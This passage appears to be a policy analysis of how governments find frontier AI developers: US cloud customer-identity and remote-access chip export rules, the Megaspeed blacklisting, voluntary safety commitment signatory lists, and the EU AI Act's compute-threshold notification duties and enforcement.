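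The privacy objection is that the proposal would have made cloud companies keep payment details and access logs for large numbers of foreigners who had done nothing suspicious. When the department asked for early views in 2021, commenters raised conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. The department replied that those laws either did not protect the information or exempted it, and it dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers. For AI, a compute threshold would answer the objection better because it would leave out small customers. The department could not use one for the identity checks, since a hacker may need only a single server.

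Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because sophisticated attackers know how to get around them. This objection is stronger for hackers than for AI developers. Someone who needs one server can use a stolen credit card, but a developer who needs thousands of chips for months has to negotiate a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars. The developer could still sign through a company set up for the purpose. The proposal's rule on beneficial owners was meant to expose this, but an owner could divide the shares among five relatives at 20% each, and the provider would then have to find out who really controlled the company.

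Customers might also move to foreign clouds. Commenters in 2021 warned that American companies would lose business, and the government would also lose sight of those customers. Egan and Heim propose persuading other countries to adopt similar checks, but that would take years and leave out the countries of most concern to the United States. Most of the advanced chips in foreign clouds are American designs and fall under US export law, so the government can also attach conditions to the chips, wherever they are. It began moving toward this in 2025.

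The hardest gap to close is developers that own their chips. Heim and colleagues suggest treating these developers' computing arms as cloud providers. That could work for companies within the government's reach, but those companies would again be reporting on themselves.

### Renting chips abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security also barred exporters from sending such chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ranks of importers, as companies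 there built data centers to serve Chinese customers.

The Bureau's guidance seemed to allow this. It had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to regulate the data centers directly with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule offered approved data center operators a standing authorization if they met conditions and reported to the Bureau. The Bureau designed these authorizations for data centers where different companies own the building, own the chips, guard the site and use the computing power. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

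The replacement, an interim final rule, came on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It requires a license if an exporter knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in all. Linked data centers that share work count as one. A data center that already has the chips also needs a license if it later begins giving a restricted company that much access. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators already providing such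 access have 90 days from the effective date to get a license, or until about 17 February 2027.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects chip sellers to obtain and keep records of the checks that a foreign data center makes on its own customers, including whether people in restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data center will not supply enough information, the seller has to treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. Knowledge is defined as in the 2024 proposal, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking about the data center's customers.

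Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule covers foreign data centers that no American company owns. Its threshold is also far lower. Running 16-bit operations at a third of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could perhaps still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but training a frontier model that way would be awkward.

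The rule is weaker as a means of finding developers, though. Sellers and data centers have to establish where a customer's owners are, but not what the customer is training. The records stay with the companies unless the Bureau asks for them. The Bureau learns about customers mainly from license applications and from operators that must report using an exemption for commercial recommender systems (software that suggests products or videos). A French or Emirati developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model in Malaysia would not have to appear in any of these records or filings.

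The Bureau maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies through third countries was illegal under the 2023 rule even before November 2026. Many companies had thought the rule allowed it. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote use, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out this history, which would presumably help anyone who challenged the rule in court.

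Congress could settle the question by passing a law. In November 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach chip provisions to the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that the candidates included an updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them, and the Chip Security Act, which in its original form would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, but the final text had not been settled at the start of December. Knowing a chip's location would help detect smuggling but would not reveal who was renting the chip.

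Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, told data center operators in November that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. An operator could still rent nearly half of its capacity to a single Chinese developer. Nvidia has also said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

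### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to find out who uses a data center, even when the chip seller and the US government both know the company well. It began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business and grew quickly during the AI boom. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, citing Bloomberg's review of trade records, reports that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, a Chinese technology group that develops AI models.

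In 2024 US authorities began investigating possible violations of export controls. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the following month. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, so they need a license to buy American technology and will probably not get one. The listing followed several weeks of press coverage and criticism of the department from lawmakers and from the Treasury secretary, who questioned whether Nvidia had known its client.

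One claim under investigation is that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would have been illegal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department has a criminal investigation open but had brought no charges by late November. The Entity List notice cites a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, but the notice contains no finding that diversion happened. US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls that groundless, and no court has ruled on it.

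The other claim, that Megaspeed rented chips outside China to a Chinese company, has better support because it rests on trade records and reporting. Such a rental was probably lawful under the Bureau's earlier guidance but probably not under its current reading of the 2023 rule. The list also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called that listing erroneous and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

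A working identity check would have recorded Alibaba as a customer when the rental began. No rule then in force required Megaspeed to identify its customers to the US government. The 2024 proposal would not have either, because Megaspeed was a foreign company running its own machines. Nvidia's sales records could show who had bought the chips, but only Megaspeed had the customer accounts. Under the November rule, Nvidia would have to ask for evidence of Megaspeed's customer checks before selling to it, but that evidence would still come from Megaspeed.

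## Companies that signed voluntary commitments

Governments have also gathered names by asking companies to sign voluntary commitments on AI safety. The lists of signatories are public, so a regulator with no records of its own could start by writing to every company on them. The four most notable lists are two from the White House, one from a summit in Seoul and one from the European Union.

### How companies came to sign

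President Biden convened seven companies at the White House on 21 July 2023. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They promised, among other things, to test their systems before release, protect the parameters of unreleased models and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

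The second list came from the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names them all, including Zhipu from China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company will measure the risks of its most advanced models and which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below the level it considered intolerable, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before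 the French summit. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on providers, the companies that develop a model and place it on the market. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code to help providers comply. Providers don't need an invitation and can sign by filling in a form and emailing it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By April 2026 it had 28 full signatories, but by August it had only 21. Eight little-known companies, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, had dropped off the list, and one new company, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission did not explain the change on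 its page.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the act's transparency and copyright rules. xAI called the code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign any of the code.

President Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the newest set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page agreement that is not enforceable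 in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder, and executives from the chipmaker AMD and from Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

### The lists side by side

Together the four lists contain 39 companies, 27 of which appear on only one list. The table uses the Seoul list as it stood after February 2025 and the EU list of September 2026.

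| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024–25 | EU Code | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | refused | yes |
| Nvidia | yes | yes | no | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | safety chapter only | yes |
| Inflection | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mistral | no | yes | yes | no |
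| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | yes | no | no | no |
| 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | no | yes | no | no |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | no | no | yes | no |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | no | no | no | no |
| **Number of companies** | 16 | 20 | 22 | 6 |

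Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four. These are also the three companies that a regulator would need the least help to find.

The table includes Alibaba and DeepSeek because both are among the nine leading developers covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices. The other seven are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The institute chose them mainly from a public ranking of models in April 2026, but it also considered evidence of continued investment and wanted to include North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

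The nine leading developers give a rough measure of how complete each list is. Seven are on the Seoul list, five on the EU Code's, five on the 2026 accord's, and four on the earlier White House list. The four lists combined still include only seven, because every leading developer on the other three also signed at Seoul. The true shares are probably lower, because the institute didn't set out to include every leading developer, and a public ranking leaves out any company that has trained a large model but not released it.

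### Which companies published a safety framework

The Seoul promise is the easiest to check from outside, since anyone can see whether a company has put a framework on its website. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of these frameworks. Its latest count of all 20 signatories, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), lists twelve that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

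According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no frontier safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept it.

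The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test in February 2025, just after the deadline. It found that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of the commitment. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which METR later counted as having published safety policies.

The Future of Life Institute has newer evidence, up to 3 June 2026, but covers only seven of the signatories. It found that Z.ai still had not published a framework, and it advised Mistral to publish a full one. It also reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Publishing a framework therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will pause when it said it would.

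A regulator looking for developers can't rely much on which companies published frameworks. Naver and Magic published them, but neither is among the institute's nine companies. Z.ai and Mistral are among the nine but had not published full frameworks by June 2026. A missing framework could mean that a company has no model advanced enough to need one, or that it has such a model and did not keep its commitment, and a regulator can't tell which without asking.

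### What a regulator learns from a signature

When a company signs a voluntary commitment, the regulator gains a contact to call if the company has a serious accident. In the EU, companies send the signed form to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the office chairs a task force of signatories. The companies behind the 2026 accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

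Signing is also a weak admission that a company works on AI. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that a provider with no model posing systemic risk, and no plan to develop one, may still sign the safety chapter, though it then has to specify the models concerned. The public list doesn't show which chapters a company signed, except in xAI's case. The Commission says that the safety chapter matters only to a small number of providers, so a frontier rule probably wouldn't cover most of the 22 companies listed. Fastweb, for example, is an Italian telephone company, and ServiceNow sells software for managing office work.

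A company's public refusal to sign can be nearly as informative as a signature. Meta had no reason to reject a code for providers of general-purpose models unless it expected the AI Act to apply to it. Meta still has to comply with the act by other means, and the Commission knows to ask how.

None of the lists of signatories includes how much training compute a company uses, where its computing clusters are or what it is training now. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, both develop their own models and rent chips to other developers, but their signatures do not show which models they trained themselves or whose models were in their data centers. Companies also sign under a single corporate name, while the legal developer may be a subsidiary in another country.

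Lists of signatories also go out of date. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. A regulator using the Seoul list two years later would still find Inflection on it, but could not tell from the list whether the company was still training large models.

### Invited companies and volunteers

Invitations to sign voluntary commitments favor well-known companies, because someone has to think of a company before inviting it. The UK government said in 2024 that the Seoul signatories represented "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". DeepSeek was not among them. It became famous in January 2025, and when the list grew a few weeks later, the new names included two Chinese companies but still not DeepSeek. The governments don't appear to have published whom they invited, so outsiders can't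 tell whether DeepSeek and Alibaba declined or were never invited. The difference matters because a company that declines has at least been in touch with the government.

Hosts also tend to invite companies from their own country. Two of the original 16 at Seoul, Naver and Samsung, are South Korean, and neither appears on any of the other lists. All six signatories of the 2026 accord are American. Nvidia, one of the six, needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips in many countries, so it has a strong interest in good relations with the White House. That doesn't prove it signed for this reason, since Microsoft and Amazon also have much to gain from good relations and did not sign.

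The EU's open list has a different bias because companies decide for themselves whether to join. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more trust, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits matter most to companies that already expect the Commission's attention. A small company may also sign for the publicity, which could explain some of the obscure names on the early list. A developer that wants to avoid the Commission's attention gains nothing by signing. The US administration also disputed that signing was voluntary, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

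Comparing the two signatory lists does not correct for missing companies. All six companies in the 2026 accord were already among the 20 on the Seoul list, so the capture-recapture method estimates a total of 20 × 6 ÷ 6, or 20. This is too low, because the Seoul list missed at least Alibaba and DeepSeek. The method needs independent lists, and these were not independent because the governments behind them approached the same famous American companies. Cloud companies' customer records would make a better second list because they include obscure customers as well as well-known ones.

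### Signing before the law applies

One clear advantage of signatures over legal registers is speed. The Commission asked existing providers to sign by 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, partly so that the AI Office would know in advance who intended to follow the code. In the United States, the first White House list, which named seven companies in July 2023, came three months before Executive Order 14110 and six months before the Commerce Department's survey of developers. The department has not said how it chose the companies it surveyed, but those seven would have been an obvious place to start.

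Officials and researchers could also read companies' safety frameworks before any law required companies to publish them. According to METR, the first company adopted one in September 2023, two years before California passed its frontier AI law. The frameworks vary widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria and found that the commitments were often too vague to show whether a company had kept them.

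Lawmakers have borrowed from these promises. California now requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which is close to what the companies promised at Seoul. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in its reporting requirements. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the 2026 accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

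There is no sign that lawmakers used the lists of signatories to decide which companies to cover. California's law identifies large frontier developers by their training compute and revenue, so coverage doesn't depend on whether a company signed voluntary commitments, as Naver did at Seoul and DeepSeek did not.

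## Notifying the European Commission under the AI Act

A provider must notify the Commission if its model is powerful enough, even if it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that ignore it. Like the rule the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, it relies on companies to report themselves, but only the EU's became law.

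Articles 51 to 54 of the AI Act set out the notification procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets them. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Two thresholds

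The act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The act has no numerical test for this, so the Commission set one in its guidelines. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

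The Commission treats this number as an indicator and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less compute than this number may still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must notify the Commission only if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission therefore has no register of the other providers, and the published summaries are the nearest substitute.

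Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of New York's, so the EU rule should cover considerably more companies.

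The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Its web page for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review". If the Commission raised the threshold, some providers would no longer have to notify it.

### The two-week notice

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training, or of learning that it will cross it. Developers have to reserve their chips well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then. The Commission should therefore learn of a new model months before the public does.

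The notice must include the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. The guidelines do not require the provider to identify the computing cluster's location or owner. A provider that bases its estimate on its hardware might reveal how many chips it used, but the Commission could still not know where the provider trains its models.

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 5,000 H100s for 60 days. At a third of their maximum 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, so the company would not have to notify the Commission. But the Commission expects it to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. If the company later used another 2 × 10^24 operations to improve the model, the total would reach about 1.1 × 10^25, and it would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

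The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. The company's estimate of 8.6 × 10^24 would therefore have been acceptable even if the true initial figure had been as high as 1.1 × 10^25. This means that an honest provider just above the threshold might never notify the Commission.

The provider must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 private training examples and keeps only the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Tests of the finished model do not count, and neither do failed experiments that only taught the staff something. Every operation counts equally, whether the chip used 8 bits or 32, so the EU avoids the ambiguity over precision that affected the US cluster trigger.

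The most important exclusion is probably for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The developer must count the compute used to generate the outputs, unless the outputs are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and remain well under 10^25, and the Commission would have to find it itself.

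### Contesting the classification, and designation

A provider can argue in its notice that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It might submit test scores showing that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones. This will become easier to show for a model of a given size as the most advanced models improve, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. A provider cannot rely on its safety measures, though, because the Commission considers that they manage a systemic risk but do not remove it.

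A provider that contests its model's classification must comply with the systemic-risk rules while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, those duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission still learns who is training large models, because a provider must notify it before contesting the classification.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notice from the provider, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. When judging whether a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to the most advanced ones, the Commission can consider how autonomously it works and what tools it can use. These criteria could allow it to designate a distilled model. Once six months have passed since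 the designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model if its provider should have notified and did not. The provider then has all the systemic-risk duties from the day its model met the test, so failing to notify does not postpone them. The provider also risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while the maximum fine under the US survey regulation is $10,000.

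The Scientific Panel could help identify such providers, but it is unlikely to have sent many alerts in the first year of the rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from the end of July, says that the 60-member panel had recently held its first meeting.

### The missing list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026. The July press release does not mention one, and the Commission's page for providers gives an email address for notifications without naming any model with systemic risk. Neither mentions the Commission designating a model.

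Confidentiality might explain part of the delay, since a notice sent before training reveals a company's plans to its competitors. But it is a weak reason to leave out models that anyone in Europe can already buy or download.

The list would also help the Commission find providers it has missed, because researchers, competitors and former employees could compare it with the models they know of and report any that were absent. The Commission may well have a good internal list, but nobody outside the Commission can check it.

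### What "placing on the market" leaves out

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. Offering it through a cloud service, putting it in a phone app and uploading it for download all count.

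The notification requirement applies regardless of where the company is or where it trained the model. The French developer renting American-owned chips near Oslo would have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell its model in the EU and expected to exceed 10^25 operations. A developer in Texas or Beijing would too. The American cloud company and the owner of the Norwegian building would have nothing to report, because the act's rules on general-purpose models apply only to providers.

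The provider may also be a different company from the developer. If a bank hires a laboratory to train a model and then offers the model under its own name, the bank is the provider, and the Commission might never learn which laboratory trained it.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places its model on the market. This gives the Commission a contact within its jurisdiction. But the requirement doesn't help the Commission find providers that ignore it, because the Commission can only notice that a representative is missing if it already knows about the model.

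A foreign developer can also stay outside the rules by clearly excluding the EU from where others may distribute or use its model. If a European company builds the model into a product despite this, the Commission treats that company as the provider. The company would have to work out how much compute the developer used to train the model, probably without access to the developer's records.

According to the European Commission's FAQ on the act, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market "at least if" the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. A bank that used its own model to decide on loans would be covered, but a developer that used a model only to help its researchers design the next one might not be. The act does not cover models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

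The gap is narrower for models that a developer intends to release, because the developer has to notify the Commission before training. The Commission should therefore know about the model during any months of internal use before release. It would not necessarily learn of a model, however powerful, that the developer never meant to offer in the EU. The developer would have to decide for itself whether its internal use counted, and the words "at least if" leave that unclear.

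### Modified and open-source models

Companies often adapt models that others have trained, and the Commission did not want each of them to become a provider. Its guidelines therefore set another indicator, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, at least by Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about 1%, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify.

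If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, its limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. This can be much stricter than the normal rule. For example, a company that spends 10^25 operations modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^25 isn't a provider if it knows the original figure, because its limit is a third of that figure, 2 × 10^25. Under the substitute limit, the same company would be a provider.

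A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, even if the modification took less than 10^25 operations. A company whose modification stays below the limit for becoming a provider has nothing to notify. In the first version of the example, the company would have spent about $7 million, at 2024 rental prices, changing a powerful model, and the Commission might not have heard about the change.

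When the original provider modifies its own model, however, the Commission treats everything it develops from the same large pre-training run (the initial run, which gives a model its general abilities) as one model, even if it sells later versions under new names. The provider therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission of every release. Under this rule, outsiders also can't count models from product announcements, because they may not know which releases share a pre-training run.

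Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are publicly visible, but the company responsible for one is not always easy to identify. Some qualify for the act's open-source exemption, which frees the provider from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, documenting the model for companies that build on it, and appointing an EU representative. The provider must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

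A license that forbids commercial use does not qualify for the exemption, nor does one that requires large companies to get a separate license. The exemption also does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must still notify the Commission. Below that level, a small foreign team using a qualifying license could lawfully release a model in the EU without giving the Commission a contact there.

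### The first year and the 2026 amendments

The act gave providers a year to adjust before enforcement, but the Commission expected them to notify it by 16 August 2025 if they had trained, were training or planned to train a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August. In its FAQ, the Commission called notification one of the more straightforward duties and told providers to comply "without any further delay". That wording may mean some notices were late, though the Commission has not published how many it received.

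Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this presumably covers notification. Since later versions of a model count as the same model, a version released in late 2026 could still fall under the transition period. A company could therefore lawfully sell a very large model in the EU without having notified the Commission yet, and outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from a breach.

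EU lawmakers amended the act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. According to the Commission, the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The amendments appear to have left Articles 51 to 54 unchanged, since the Commission mentions no change to the notification procedure and its guidance still includes the 10^25 presumption. Legal changes affecting notification are more likely to come from the review of the threshold.

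### Staff, complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office was small when it took on these powers. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. More staff can read more notices and press coverage, but that won't help them find a model its developer has kept secret.

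The office also launched three channels for other people to send it information. The first, the Complaint Tool, is open to anyone, but it concerns AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made its underlying model.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These articles cover documentation, copyright and safety. The duty to notify is in Article 52, so the channel is not for reporting a failure to notify. A complaint about safety could still lead the AI Office to an unnotified model. But the complainant has to give its name, and a company that depends on a supplier's model may not want to report that supplier.

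The Whistleblower Tool is more promising for finding undisclosed training. It accepts anonymous reports from people who work with AI providers, and an engineer may know the size of a training run long before the model is publicly named. Its use for this purpose depends on staff knowing the notification rule and how the law applies to their employer. The AI Office keeps the reports confidential, so the public may never learn whether a tip exposed a provider.

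The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" and that it will use formal powers where these are not enough. It also says that most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed the code of practice, so it must have some idea of who all the relevant providers are, including those that did not sign.

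In March, Bertuzzi (2026) cited an official as saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory training-data summary. The same month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed five published summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. None came from OpenAI, Google or xAI, although the transition period may excuse some of the missing summaries.

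The summaries are therefore a poor way to find large providers. A regulator that searched them in March would have found Hugging Face and the Swiss team behind the Apertus model, but not OpenAI.

### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

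Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right if the spokesman had already confirmed the requests by the 26th. That date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that she posted about the requests on the weekend of 29–30 August and that the Commission confirmed them again on 1 September.

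The Commission sent companies two sets of questions, one about safety and security, including independent testing, and the other about copyright compliance and training data. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the requests went to more than 30 companies across the two areas, as TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports. Virkkunen later said in an interview that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, but the Commission's statements don't support this.

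The Commission did not publish the names, saying that these were simple requests and that its talks with all the companies were continuing. Virkkunen has since confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to notify. A regulation that entered into force on 10 August sets out the procedure for imposing such fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

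The copyright requests are the better evidence of whether the AI Office can find providers that stay silent. According to Mondaq, the recipients had neither published a detailed training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the office. The office still identified about 20 of them, so it does not depend entirely on providers coming forward.

But these were probably the easy cases. A provider must publish a summary once its model is on the market, so the AI Office could have searched any public catalog of released models for those without one. That method works for a well-known model whose maker won't answer emails, but less well for obscure models above 10^23 operations, which may be very numerous because they cost so little to train. It would not find unreleased models.

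The safety requests are weaker evidence of the AI Office's ability to find companies. Ten companies received them, and the Future of Life Institute's index lists nine leading developers, so the office may have reached all nine. Most of the recipients' names are secret, however, so outsiders can't compare the two lists. It is also unclear whether the recipients had notified the Commission of their models under Article 52 or the office picked them from news coverage and public rankings.

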